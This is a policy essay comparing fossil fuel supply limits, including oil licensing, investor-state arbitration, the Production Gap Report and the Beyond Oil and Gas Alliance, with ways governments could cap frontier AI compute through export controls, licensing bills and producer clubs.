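The United States is the main exception to public ownership. A landowner there usually owns the minerals underneath and can sell or lease them separately from the surface. Federal land and waters supply only about a quarter of American oil, so a president who stopped leasing them would leave most production untouched. State governments can restrict drilling on private land, as New York did when it banned fracking, but they may have to compensate the owners. In 1922 the Supreme Court ruled for a coal company that challenged a Pennsylvania ban on mining that would make houses subside. It held that the law went too far in destroying the company's property rights. In 1987 the Court narrowly upheld a similar law.

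An American ban on large training runs would raise the same question about compensation. Developers could still use their chips to serve customers, though, which should weaken any claim that the government had taken their property.

### Why governments keep drilling

National oil companies, which governments own wholly or in part, produced about 54% of the world's oil and 50% of its gas in 2025, according to *Santa Marta*, from the nonprofit Natural Resource Governance Institute. They control close to 60% of reserves, according to the International Energy Agency's *Advancing Methane Emissions Reductions by National Oil Companies*. Saudi Aramco and Iran's national company together produce roughly as much as the seven largest Western companies combined.

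A government could tell its state-owned oil company to stop opening new fields, but it would lose income that many governments depend on. Colombia's Ecopetrol contributed the equivalent of about 11% of the national budget in 2023, more than the country allocated to education. In the Niger Delta, royalties pay for 70–80% of local budgets.

There is also a financial argument for restraint. NRGI estimates that around $400 billion, about a quarter of the investment national oil companies planned for 2023–2032, may not break even if demand falls in line with climate pledges. That should worry finance ministries. But conflict in the Middle East pushed oil above $100 a barrel in the spring of 2026, and high prices tempt governments to drill more.

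Contracts are another obstacle. Thousands of investment treaties let foreign companies bring claims against governments before arbitrators instead of national courts, a system called investor-state dispute settlement (ISDS). *Santa Marta conference highlights legal barriers to the energy transition* (Cotula and Tienhaara, 2026) describes a claim over Latin America's largest open-pit coal mine. Colombia's Constitutional Court suspended an extension of the mine in 2017 after Indigenous communities sued. In 2021 the mine's Swiss owner, Glencore, began a claim for nearly $500 million, so the government may have to pay for a decision its judges made. *COP30 TAFF roadmap submission* (Tienhaara) lists similar cases against the Netherlands, Germany, Canada and Australia over coal power. In 2022 Tienhaara and colleagues estimated that cancelling oil and gas projects around the world could lead to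 claims of up to $340 billion.

Leaving an investment treaty does not end the risk quickly, because most treaties between two countries protect existing investments for another 5 to 20 years after one side withdraws, unless both agree otherwise. The organizers of the Santa Marta conference put investor-state dispute settlement (ISDS) on the agenda, but their summary reported no clear outcome. Cotula and Tienhaara point out that the environment ministries that usually attend climate talks do not control investment treaties.

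### Rockhopper v. Italy

In August 2014 the British company Rockhopper paid about €36 million for the rights to Ombrina Mare, an oil and gas field in the Adriatic, according to *Rockhopper Exploration Plc v. Italian Republic*. The purchase included an exploration permit and an application, pending since 2008, for a production concession. In December 2015 Italy banned oil and gas production within 12 nautical miles of its coast, citing the environment and safety, according to *The Rockhopper Annulment*. It then refused the concession.

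Rockhopper brought a claim under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments. Italy had left the treaty at the start of 2016, but existing investments remained protected for 20 more years. In August 2022 the arbitrators ruled that the refusal was an unlawful expropriation and ordered Italy to pay €190 million plus interest, according to Climate Case Chart's *Rockhopper v. Italy*. That was about five times what Rockhopper had paid for a field that had never gone into production. The arbitrators reasoned that Rockhopper had gained a right to the concession when Italy approved the project's environmental assessment in 2015.

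In June 2025 a review committee annulled the award because one of the three arbitrators had failed to disclose relevant information. The committee did not decide whether Italy's refusal was lawful. The IISD's *Rockhopper Launches New ICSID Arbitration After Award Annulment* (2026) reports that Rockhopper had insured itself against annulment and was due €31 million from the policy. The company filed its claim again, and a new tribunal was in place by April 2026. The IISD's *New Tribunal Constituted for Rockhopper v. Italy Resubmission* warns that a finding against Italy could expose other states to substantial liability for similar bans.

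Governments that may later want to halt AI development should therefore be careful about what they approve now. If a country approved a foreign company's plan for a huge training cluster and then banned large training runs, the company could argue that it already had a right to proceed. An American developer could not use an investment treaty against its own government, but it could use one against some of the foreign countries where it builds data centers. Members of an AI treaty could agree in advance to exclude such claims among themselves. Australia and New Zealand have used side letters to trade agreements to exclude ISDS with certain partners.

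### Who owns the inputs to AI

A few companies control most of the specialized inputs to frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. The table's chip and data center figures come from Epoch AI, and the staff estimate comes from MIRI.

| Input | Main owners | Concentration | Who has jurisdiction |
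|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon; Huawei in China | Nvidia chips provided over 60% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 | United States; China for Huawei |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC | About 90% of the most advanced processors | Taiwan |
| Memory for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all of the fastest type | South Korea, United States |
| Lithography machines | ASML | The only supplier of the most advanced type | Netherlands |
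| Data centers | Cloud companies and AI developers | In early 2025, about 75% of the capacity of known large clusters was in the United States and 15% in China | The country where they stand |
| Electricity | Thousands of utilities and generators | Low | National and local regulators |
| Staff | Nobody; employees can leave | Thousands or tens of thousands of people | The countries where they live and work |
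| Model weights | Frontier labs; anyone, once published | Roughly five labs at the frontier | Mainly the United States; nobody in practice, once published |

American jurisdiction extends further than the table shows, because US export rules also cover many foreign products made with American technology. In 2020 the United States used those rules to stop TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. The Dutch government has never licensed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China.

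Muhammad Amir argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, an opinion piece for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that governments have nevertheless lost the power to impose a halt. Data, algorithms, computing power and talent are spread across the world economy, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making fairly advanced chips for Huawei within a year of tighter American export controls. This seems right for data and algorithms but exaggerated for computing power. SMIC's chips were well behind TSMC's best, and training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips. But export controls won't give the United States a veto over Chinese AI for long.

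### What governments can already do

Export licensing is the fastest of the existing powers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the order followed reports that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that night (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff for one of the models. It ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control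 directive* (2026).

The government needed only a letter, not a new law, to take two frontier models out of use. But this was nearly the opposite of a supply-side limit on expansion, because the order took existing services away from users and did not limit the next training run.

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. The Commerce Department had said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely is not an export, and Mayer Brown points out that Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. One of Anthropic's customers sued. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the order's breadth unprecedented and says that such private letters leave the public unaware of the threat that supposedly justifies them.

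Other powers act more slowly or less directly:

- **Building and grid permits.** Local governments can refuse a data center, and regulators can refuse it a grid connection. Singapore stopped approving new data centers from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much electricity. A refusal holds back everyday use as well as training.
- **Merger and investment law.** Governments can block takeovers, as American regulators tried to do when Nvidia wanted to buy the chip designer Arm. Nvidia gave up in 2022. These laws affect who owns an input, but not how much training the owner does.
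- **Emergency industrial powers.** In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It required only reports, but it is the closest the United States has come to a register of frontier training.
- **Procurement.** A government can refuse to buy from a company. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Governments can therefore use this power to punish restraint as well as recklessness.

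China already has something closer to a licence. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public, though the rule does not cover training.

The American government has been moving in the same direction without a statute. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reported that the government asked developers in a June executive order for up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The order gave the government no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finalized a testing framework in August but had not published it by September. Conner (2026),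 in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have also made voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

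### Three bills in Congress

A licence that courts would reliably enforce probably requires a new law. In July, House members proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). By December, Congress had three broader proposals, none of them law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

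Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organizations to check the models.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The regulator could also hold developers to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models".

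That last power makes the SAFE AI Act the only one of the three that could work as a supply-side limit. Under the MONITOR Act, a company could finish training a dangerous model and keep it, which would be like letting an oil company drill a well but barring it from selling the oil. Barring the sale would at least prevent the emissions, but an unreleased model could still escape, be stolen or help its developer build the next one.

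The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is delay. The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months. At its recent rate of growth, training compute would increase about elevenfold in that time.

The regulator would also need enough skilled staff to evaluate each new model. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that because there are only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

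### Few owners and no licence

Governments often license things they don't own, so the absence of a licence is a smaller obstacle than it first appears. Private companies need government approval to sell their new drugs or carry passengers on their airliners, and Congress could require similar approval for large training runs. Passing the law would take time and the companies would fight it, but once it passed, inspectors would have only a handful of developers to watch, compared with thousands of producers in the American oil industry.

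Because frontier AI is privately owned, governments don't yet depend on it for their budgets as oil states depend on drilling. Some popular proposals, such as paying AI revenue into permanent funds or buying large government stakes in developers, would give governments a direct financial reason to keep frontier scaling going. The United States already took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025. Campaigners for a halt should be wary of such arrangements, even though sharing AI's profits may be fair in other respects.

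On balance, private control makes a halt slower to authorize but easier to carry out. The United States could stop most of today's frontier training with one law, whereas no single country could stop most oil production. The US government has been reluctant to do so because it sees AI as a source of military and economic strength, and it would probably be just as reluctant if it owned the laboratories. However, as better methods lower the cost of reaching a given capability, more companies will be able to afford it, and the law may have to cover fifty developers rather than five.

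## Measuring planned expansion against a safe limit

A government that can refuse licences still has to decide how many to refuse. For fossil fuels, researchers add up how much governments plan to produce and compare the total with the amount that would keep warming within an agreed limit. The best-known comparison is the Production Gap Report, which the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) and its partners began in 2019. It now comes out every two years, most recently in September 2025 with the fifth edition.

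### From national plans to a gap

The *Online Appendix to the 2023 Production Gap Report* (SEI, Climate Analytics, E3G, IISD and UNEP, 2023) describes the method. The latest edition follows the same steps, using plans as of August 2025 (SEI, Climate Analytics and IISD, *About This Report*, 2025).

The researchers start by collecting production plans and projections from large producers. In 2023 they found usable figures for 19 countries, which together supplied about 80% of the world's fossil fuels. They convert tonnes, barrels and cubic meters into units of energy. If a country's figures stop before 2050, they extend them using the International Energy Agency's projections under existing policies. They then scale the total up to the whole world:

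world plans = combined plans of the countries with data ÷ those countries' expected share of world output

Nine countries have usable figures for coal, and the agency expected them to mine 91% of the world's coal in 2030. If their plans totaled 91 units, the estimate for the world would be 100.

The safe level comes from computer models that calculate the cheapest way to meet a temperature goal. The 2023 analysis began with 97 scenarios that give at least an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C by 2100, with little or no overshoot. The researchers discarded scenarios that delayed action, relied on implausible amounts of tree planting or carbon burial, or were not on course for net-zero emissions by 2100, which left 36. The safe level for a given year is the median output across those 36, and the gap is planned output minus that median.

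In 2025 the gap was wider than before. Broekhoff, Ghosh and Burton (2025), in *The Production Gap Report 2025*, put planned output for 2030 at 120% above the 1.5°C level, up from 110% in the 2023 edition. The breakdown by fuel comes from the Mail & Guardian:

| Planned output in 2030 | Above the 1.5°C level | Above the 2°C level |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 500% | 330% |
| Oil | 31% | 16% |
| Gas | 92% | 33% |
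| All three | 120% | 77% |

Of every 100 tonnes of coal that governments plan to mine in 2030, about 17 are consistent with the 1.5°C benchmark. The gap is much smaller for oil because, in the models, coal is replaced first and oil declines slowly.

Seventeen of the 20 countries the report profiles planned to increase production, according to Gas Outlook's *Countries plan fossil fuels expansion that could wreck climate targets*. India wanted to raise coal output from about 1 billion tonnes a year to 1.5 billion by 2030. Qatar planned to expand its capacity to liquefy gas from 77 million tonnes a year to 142 million.

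The *Production Gap Report* (2025) also finds that governments' planned fossil fuel production for 2030 is 35% above the level implied by their own climate pledges. This is probably the most awkward figure for governments, because they cannot dismiss it by rejecting the 1.5°C goal.

### How solid is the number?

Some of the figures for planned production come from outlooks and scenarios rather than actual plans. China publishes no official production forecasts, so the 2023 analysis used outlooks from the research arms of two state-owned oil companies. For Saudi Arabian oil, it averaged two scenarios from a Saudi Aramco prospectus. For Canada, it used a scenario in which the country reaches net zero, which probably understates how much Canadian producers intend to extract.

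Actual production can differ from even accurate plans. Several exporters may be counting on the same future customers, in which case some of them will produce less than they planned. War can also disrupt supply. *Climate Emissions from Fossil Fuels Set to Fall in 2026* (Beer, 2026) reported that conflict in the Strait of Hormuz had disrupted oil and gas supplies so badly that emissions from fossil fuels were on course to fall that year.

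The benchmark also has weaknesses. Of the 36 scenarios behind the 1.5°C level, 27 came from just two families of models, so the median depends heavily on those models' assumptions. New scenarios can also change the gap even when governments haven't changed their plans. The coal gap for 2030 widened between the 2021 and 2023 editions, about half because of higher government projections and the rest because the newer scenarios phased out coal faster. The oil gap narrowed, mainly because the same scenarios had oil declining more slowly.

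The 1.5°C benchmark is also becoming unrealistic. JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026) finds that every pathway researchers have assessed now exceeds 1.5°C, at least temporarily. Planned fossil fuel production far exceeds even the level consistent with 2°C. But a change of ten percentage points between editions is not a precise measure of how governments behaved.

### Counting fields instead of plans

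Researchers can avoid some of these problems by counting the fuel itself. In 2022 the think tank Carbon Tracker and the research group Global Energy Monitor launched the Global Registry of Fossil Fuels, a public database of more than 50,000 fields and mines in 89 countries. They calculated that burning the reserves it lists would release more than 3.5 trillion tonnes of greenhouse gases, about seven times what the world could still emit while keeping warming within 1.5°C.

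Oil Change International's *Existing Fossil Fuels Threaten Pollution 7x the 1.5°C Carbon Budget* (2026) gets almost the same multiple by counting only existing extraction projects. Its budget gives a one-in-two chance of staying within 1.5°C, according to *Existing Fossil Projects Put 1.5°C Far Out of Reach* (Beer, 2026). In 2022, Kelly Trout and colleagues estimated emissions from existing projects at about 1.6 times the budget as it stood in 2018. The multiple has grown mostly because continued emissions have shrunk the remaining budget.

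This kind of count is the best argument for ending expansion. If existing fields already hold more carbon than the limit allows, new ones can't be opened within that limit unless others close early. An AI campaign would need a similar calculation to show that existing models or chips already pose as much risk as the world should accept.

### What can be counted for AI

Governments do not publish plans for AI computing power as energy ministries do for oil, so measuring an AI production gap would require outside estimates and company announcements. Epoch AI publishes most of the relevant data.

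Chip sales give the most complete picture. Epoch AI estimates them from financial reports and analysts' figures, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put deliveries at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025. Since 2024, the capacity sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months, or grown 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees hints of a slowdown, though they may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

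Data centers are harder to hide than chips because they show up in satellite images and building permits. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44% of global AI computing power. In November, Epoch AI (2026) estimated that the largest, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, could supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computing equipment. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had 946 megawatts. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

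Inspectors would have to agree on what to measure. Winer (2026), in *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI*, gives Colossus 2 a capacity of 1,246 megawatts in December, which is higher than Epoch's figure. Some of the difference may be new equipment, and some may be cooling and other systems, which Epoch's figure leaves out.

Announced data center projects cover only the near future. Epoch expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, more than any other site it tracks, and Epoch's list of the largest planned sites stops that year. Developers can turn empty land into a working data center in under two years, so many of the data centers that will matter in 2030 may not have a site yet. A newly licensed oil field, by contrast, may take ten years to produce any oil.

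Training runs most closely match what a halt would restrict, but they are the hardest to count because most leading developers keep the size of their runs secret. The tracker *Power & grid demand* still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest on record in mid-2026, probably because of this secrecy.

### A worked example

If governments capped the world's AI computing capacity at its level at the end of 2026, the cap would be about 37.5 million H100-equivalents, assuming capacity grows 2.5-fold from 15 million a year earlier. If capacity instead kept doubling every nine months, it would double four times by the end of 2029 and reach 16 times the cap, or 600 million H100-equivalents. That would exceed the cap by about 560 million, or 1,500%.

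The calculation assumes total capacity grows as fast as quarterly sales, which is roughly true when sales have grown steadily for some time. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total capacity grew 2.6× in the latest year. The calculation also ignores chips that wear out.

Some of the expected capacity may never be built. Local opposition, weak finances or a shortage of electricity could all stop a project. If a fraction f of the expected additions goes ahead, capacity in 2029 is 1 + 15f times today's:

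| Assumption | Capacity at the end of 2029 (cap = 1) | Gap above the cap |
|---|---|---|
| All expected additions go ahead | 16 | 1,500% |
| Three quarters go ahead | 12.3 | 1,130% |
| Half go ahead | 8.5 | 750% |
| A quarter go ahead | 4.8 | 380% |
| Quarterly sales stay at today's level | 3.8 | 280% |

Even if chipmakers' quarterly sales never rose above today's level, capacity would still nearly quadruple, because at the current growth rate a year's sales nearly equal all the capacity already installed. Cancelled projects can therefore greatly shrink the gap between planned expansion and the safe limit without closing it.

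Individual projects matter more if the cap applies to the largest single site. Fairwater's planned size is 118% above New Carlisle's current capacity. If Microsoft abandoned the Fairwater expansion, the largest planned site would be New Carlisle, at 1,925 megawatts, and the gap would fall to 86%. No reliable cancellation rate is available for these estimates. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) listed 20 large sites under construction in November and 8 projects that were contested, blocked or cancelled, but the two lists come from different sources and the second is probably incomplete.

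These figures cover chips for everyday use as well as training, so a gap of 1,500% does not mean frontier scaling will exceed a safe level by that much. The gap doesn't fully capture everyday use either, since Li estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year that raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

More fundamentally, today's level is an arbitrary cap. If governments set the cap at ten times today's level, the gap would shrink from 1,500% to 60%, and the data provide no basis for choosing a cap.

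### No carbon budget for AI

Climate scientists can justify a particular limit because warming rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. The best estimate is about 0.45°C for every trillion tonnes. The world emits around 42 billion tonnes a year, so five more years at that rate would add

0.45 × (5 × 42) / 1,000 ≈ 0.09°C

Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports a matching figure from the UN Environment Programme, about 0.1°C. Running the calculation backwards turns a temperature limit into a carbon budget, the amount people can still emit. It doesn't matter much who emits a tonne, or when.

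Even this budget requires a political choice, because scientists can estimate how many tonnes go with each level of risk, but governments decide how much risk to accept. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that the world could emit 500 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2020 for a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, but only 300 billion for an 83% chance. *Remaining global CO2 budgets* (2025) advises policymakers on precautionary ways to read such estimates.

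Nobody can make the equivalent conversion from computing power to risk for AI. Better methods increase what a given amount of computing power can do, and the danger also depends on safeguards and on who has the model. Risk also doesn't add up the way carbon dioxide does. A thousand small translation models may use as much computing power as one frontier model but pose far less danger.

A model's abilities don't reliably predict how much harm it will cause either. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, an openly available model, wrote working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Yet Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that polls in June and September found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. Two polls a few months apart could easily miss a rare but serious attack, so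 they are weak evidence of safety. Still, the two findings together show how hard it would be to predict the harm from the next tenfold increase in computing power.

### What could stand in for a budget?

**Capability tests** come closest to measuring the danger. Governments could agree that no developer should build a model with certain abilities, such as breaking into well-defended networks without help. A general score would be a poor substitute. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, but nobody knows whether 184 would be dangerous. Because a model can't be tested before it is trained, regulators would also need a rule for deciding which training runs could start.

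**Expert judgment** could supply that rule. A panel could ask specialists to estimate the chance of a catastrophe at several levels of training compute, and governments could set the limit where the chance became unacceptable. But experts disagree widely. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, but many researchers gave much higher or lower figures, so an average would look more precise than it was.

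**A precautionary cap** requires no estimate of risk. Governments would hold computing power near its present level, because people have some experience of living with the models it produces, and would raise the cap only when developers could show that more was safe. The International Whaling Commission set a precedent in 1982 when it voted to set commercial catch limits to zero, partly because scientists were unsure how many whales remained. The ban, which was due for review by 1990, is still in force, although Norway objected and resumed commercial hunting.

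A precautionary cap seems the most workable starting point, provided that it can be tightened in response to capability tests. The main objection is that nobody has shown that today's level is safe, and the cap would have to fall as methods improved. Its supporters would also have to admit that they chose the number out of caution, because they cannot yet estimate how much danger the next data center would add in the way that fossil fuel campaigners can estimate the warming from the next oil field.

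## Forming a club of producers: the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance

Some governments have stopped licensing new oil and gas fields without waiting for a treaty or for agreement on a safe level of production. Denmark and Costa Rica launched a club for them, the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance (BOGA), in November 2021 at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. France, Greenland, Ireland, Sweden, Wales and Quebec joined as full members. Nasralla and Abnett (2021) reported that neither Britain, the conference host, nor any major fossil fuel producer joined.

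Governments run BOGA, whereas academics and activists started the treaty campaign. A country can join the treaty bloc without changing any law, but it must restrict its own production to become a full member of BOGA. The alliance covers oil and gas but not coal, and it does not seek a treaty. Kenya and Samoa have joined both groups.

### What members promise

*Our Members*, published by the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance (BOGA), describes three tiers of membership. Core members must stop offering new licences and set a date, in line with the Paris Agreement, for ending existing production. Associate members need to do only one thing from a list that includes a partial moratorium, subsidy reform and an end to public finance for drilling abroad. The easiest item is "signalling an interest" in developing commitments before 2025, which a minister could have done in a speech. Friends support the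 alliance's declaration and say they are working towards some policy on supply.

The campaign group Oil Change International (2022) wanted BOGA to give associate members a deadline for meeting the full requirements, and to stop accepting friends that control licensing but are not developing a policy. It also asked core members to stop approving projects in areas they had already licensed. Neither the core commitment nor Britain's licensing ban restricts those projects.

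BOGA began with 12 members and friends. A year later, AFP's *Alliance to phase out hydrocarbons struggles to attract members* (2022) reported that it had grown little. Spain, Kenya and Samoa joined in December 2023, and the Danish Ministry of Climate, Energy and Utilities later counted 25 national and subnational governments, including New Zealand, which has since left. Portugal and several Pacific island states are also members. Quebec has replaced Costa Rica as co-chair alongside Denmark.

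Denmark produced about 0.1% of the world's oil and gas in 2019. Most of the other core members produce very little or none, so their combined share is probably well under 1%.

Nobody seems to have published a study that isolates BOGA's effect on production. The effect seems to have been small, because BOGA mostly gathered governments that had already acted. France passed its ban in 2017, New Zealand in 2018 and Denmark in 2020, and Greenland and Ireland stopped issuing new licences in 2021, before BOGA launched. It may have had more influence on diplomacy. Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance's *About BOGA* says the alliance convened governments at the 2022 climate conference that wanted a fossil fuel phase-out, a year before countries agreed to transition away from fossil fuels. But many other governments and campaigners were pushing for the same thing.

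### How Denmark set an end date

Denmark was the EU's largest oil producer in December 2020, when a broad majority in its parliament agreed to cancel the eighth licensing round and all later ones, and to end extraction by 2050. In *Denmark introduces cutoff date of 2050 for oil and gas extraction* (2020), the Danish Ministry of Climate, Energy and Utilities called the country the biggest producer in the world to have set an end date.

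The decision gave up fairly little oil. *Nordsøens fremtid* ("The future of the North Sea"), by the Danish Ministry of Climate, Energy and Utilities, estimated that it would cut expected output by 9–15%, or about 151 million barrels of oil equivalent, which implies that around 1.1 billion barrels were still expected. Britain's refusal of new exploration licences covers about twenty times as much as Denmark gave up. Oil companies had also lost interest in the Danish licensing round. Argus Media's *Denmark to phase out oil and gas production by 2050* (2020) reported that Total, the largest operator in the country, had already withdrawn from it. Companies could still seek licences through small rounds and for blocks next to existing fields.

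The Danish government estimated its lost revenue at about 13 billion kroner (roughly $2 billion) but stressed that the figure was uncertain, partly because of oil prices. Officials expected 87.6 billion kroner in tax from all future North Sea production if countries kept to their stated policies, but only 39 billion if the world cut emissions faster and oil prices were lower. Denmark had collected more than 540 billion kroner from the North Sea since 1972.

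Ministers chose a distant end date partly to avoid paying compensation. The climate minister, Dan Jørgensen, said that stopping in 2030 or 2040 would have meant paying companies for their platforms and equipment, according to DKNYT's *Flertal stopper ny oliejagt i Nordsøen i 2050*. A single platform cost between 1 and 10 billion kroner. Under a 2003 agreement, Denmark's main concession runs until 2042 and its holders can claim compensation for some changes in the rules, but they should have little left to claim for by 2050. The companies and a state-owned fund that holds a share of the fields will also have to pay about 41 billion kroner to remove platforms and close wells. The Danish Ministry of Climate, Energy and Utilities expected most of that cost to fall in 2043.

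The deal also had to protect workers. The IEA's *Denmark's oil and gas exploration ban* (2024) puts employment in the industry at about 4,000 jobs, including indirect ones, and support for the local area at €27 million.

The Social Democrats governed without a majority, so they negotiated the deal with five other parties, including the main conservative and liberal ones. By Danish custom, the parties to such an agreement change it only if all of them consent, although one can give notice before an election that it is leaving. The custom gives opposition parties a reason to sign, because they gain a say in later changes, and makes the policy harder to reverse.

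It does not prevent reversal. In February 2026 the government said it wanted to let exploration continue until 2050 rather than 2042, and the parties disagreed about it, according to DOI.dk's *The government's expanded oil and gas hunt in the North Sea* (2026). Such an extension would keep the end date but let companies extract more before then.

Officials expected the original deal to cut Denmark's annual emissions by only 0.15 million tonnes in 2040. They did not count any effect the deal might have as an example to other countries, although setting that example was the main reason to start BOGA.

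### How New Zealand changed its mind

New Zealand's Labour-led government stopped offering new offshore exploration permits in 2018. Existing permits stayed in force, and companies could still explore onshore in Taranaki, the country's main oil and gas region. This partial ban qualified New Zealand as an associate member of BOGA, but there was no cross-party agreement to keep it. The National Party, which opposed the ban, led the government that took office after the October 2023 election.

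BOGA told New Zealand's new government that repealing the ban would breach the country's commitment and end its membership. The climate minister, Simon Watts, still said in 2024 that he did not expect New Zealand to have to leave, according to RNZ's *Government told after election it would have to quit fossil fuel group* (2025). New Zealand left on 21 June 2025 (Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance, *New Zealand leaves the Beyond Oil & Gas Alliance*), about a month after the government budgeted NZ$200 million to support new gas fields. Parliament passed the repeal at the end of July.

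BOGA had enforced its rule, but leaving did New Zealand almost no harm. Watts told RNZ (2025) that he did not expect a significant effect on the country's reputation. The more serious threat came from trade. Greenpeace's *New Zealand first country to back out of Beyond Oil and Gas* cited foreign ministry advice that the repeal would probably breach free trade agreements with Britain and the European Union. Unlike BOGA, Britain and the EU have something to withhold, because they buy New Zealand's lamb and butter.

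### What a club can offer

Economists use the word "club" for a group that provides its members with something it can deny to everyone else. A self-interested government joins when

b + p > c

where b is the benefit that only members get, p is the penalty that outsiders suffer and c is the cost of meeting the entry condition. In a 2015 model of climate clubs, the economist William Nordhaus found that without penalties, only coalitions that cut emissions very little were stable. A small tariff on imports from non-members could hold together a large coalition that made deep cuts.

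BOGA imposes no penalty on outsiders, and its benefits are modest. Members get recognition as leaders, regular ministerial meetings and technical advice. With b and p both close to zero, the formula predicts that a club will attract governments for which c is also close to zero, which fairly describes BOGA's core members.

Money is the one thing BOGA could easily have reserved for members, but Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance's *BOGA Fund* tells applicants that "membership is not required to access the Fund." BOGA announced the $10 million fund, led by the Sequoia Climate Foundation, in 2022. The first $1 million was to help Kenya and Colombia plan a transition, according to Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance's *Beyond Oil & Gas Alliance adds new members and announces funding* (2023). The fund has since doubled to $20 million.

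Brazil, Barbados and Nigeria have also received support. In June 2026 BOGA added Kazakhstan, Trinidad and Tobago, and Chad, whose government wants to raise oil production from about 130,000 barrels a day to 250,000 by 2030 (Varin, 2026, *Kazakhstan, Chad to get fossil fuel transition funding*). Iraq, one of the world's largest oil exporters, followed in November (Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance, 2026, *Iraq establishes BOGA-NDC Partnership programme*).

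This openness makes sense because the countries that most need to plan for life after oil cannot yet afford to stop licensing it, and a members-only fund would exclude them. The grants are also too small to persuade a government to change its policy. Nigeria received an initial $800,000 for two years, which can pay for analysts but not replace oil revenue. Still, a government does not need to join BOGA to get its help.

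### A club of middle powers for AI

The United States and China host most frontier AI development, but several other countries could affect it. Two proposals from 2025 give these middle powers very different roles. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, by Alex Amadori and colleagues, suggests a coalition that would restrict dangerous AI research at home and put pressure on countries that continued it, first through export controls and later through broader sanctions. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, whose authors include Yoshua Bengio, suggests that middle powers pool their money, talent and computing power to build their own advanced AI.

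The second plan could add another competitor at the frontier, which a halt is supposed to prevent. But it starts from the fear that other countries will lose access to AI they have come to depend on, and a club could use that fear. The American order of June 2026 that barred foreigners from two Anthropic models made it much more concrete.

| Country | What it could contribute | What it would risk |
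|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines, and the servicing that keeps them running | Sales, and the American parts ASML needs |
| South Korea | Much of the fastest memory for AI chips | Chip exports, about a fifth of all its exports in 2024 |
| Japan | Specialized chemicals and machines for chipmaking | Sales, and relations with its main military ally |
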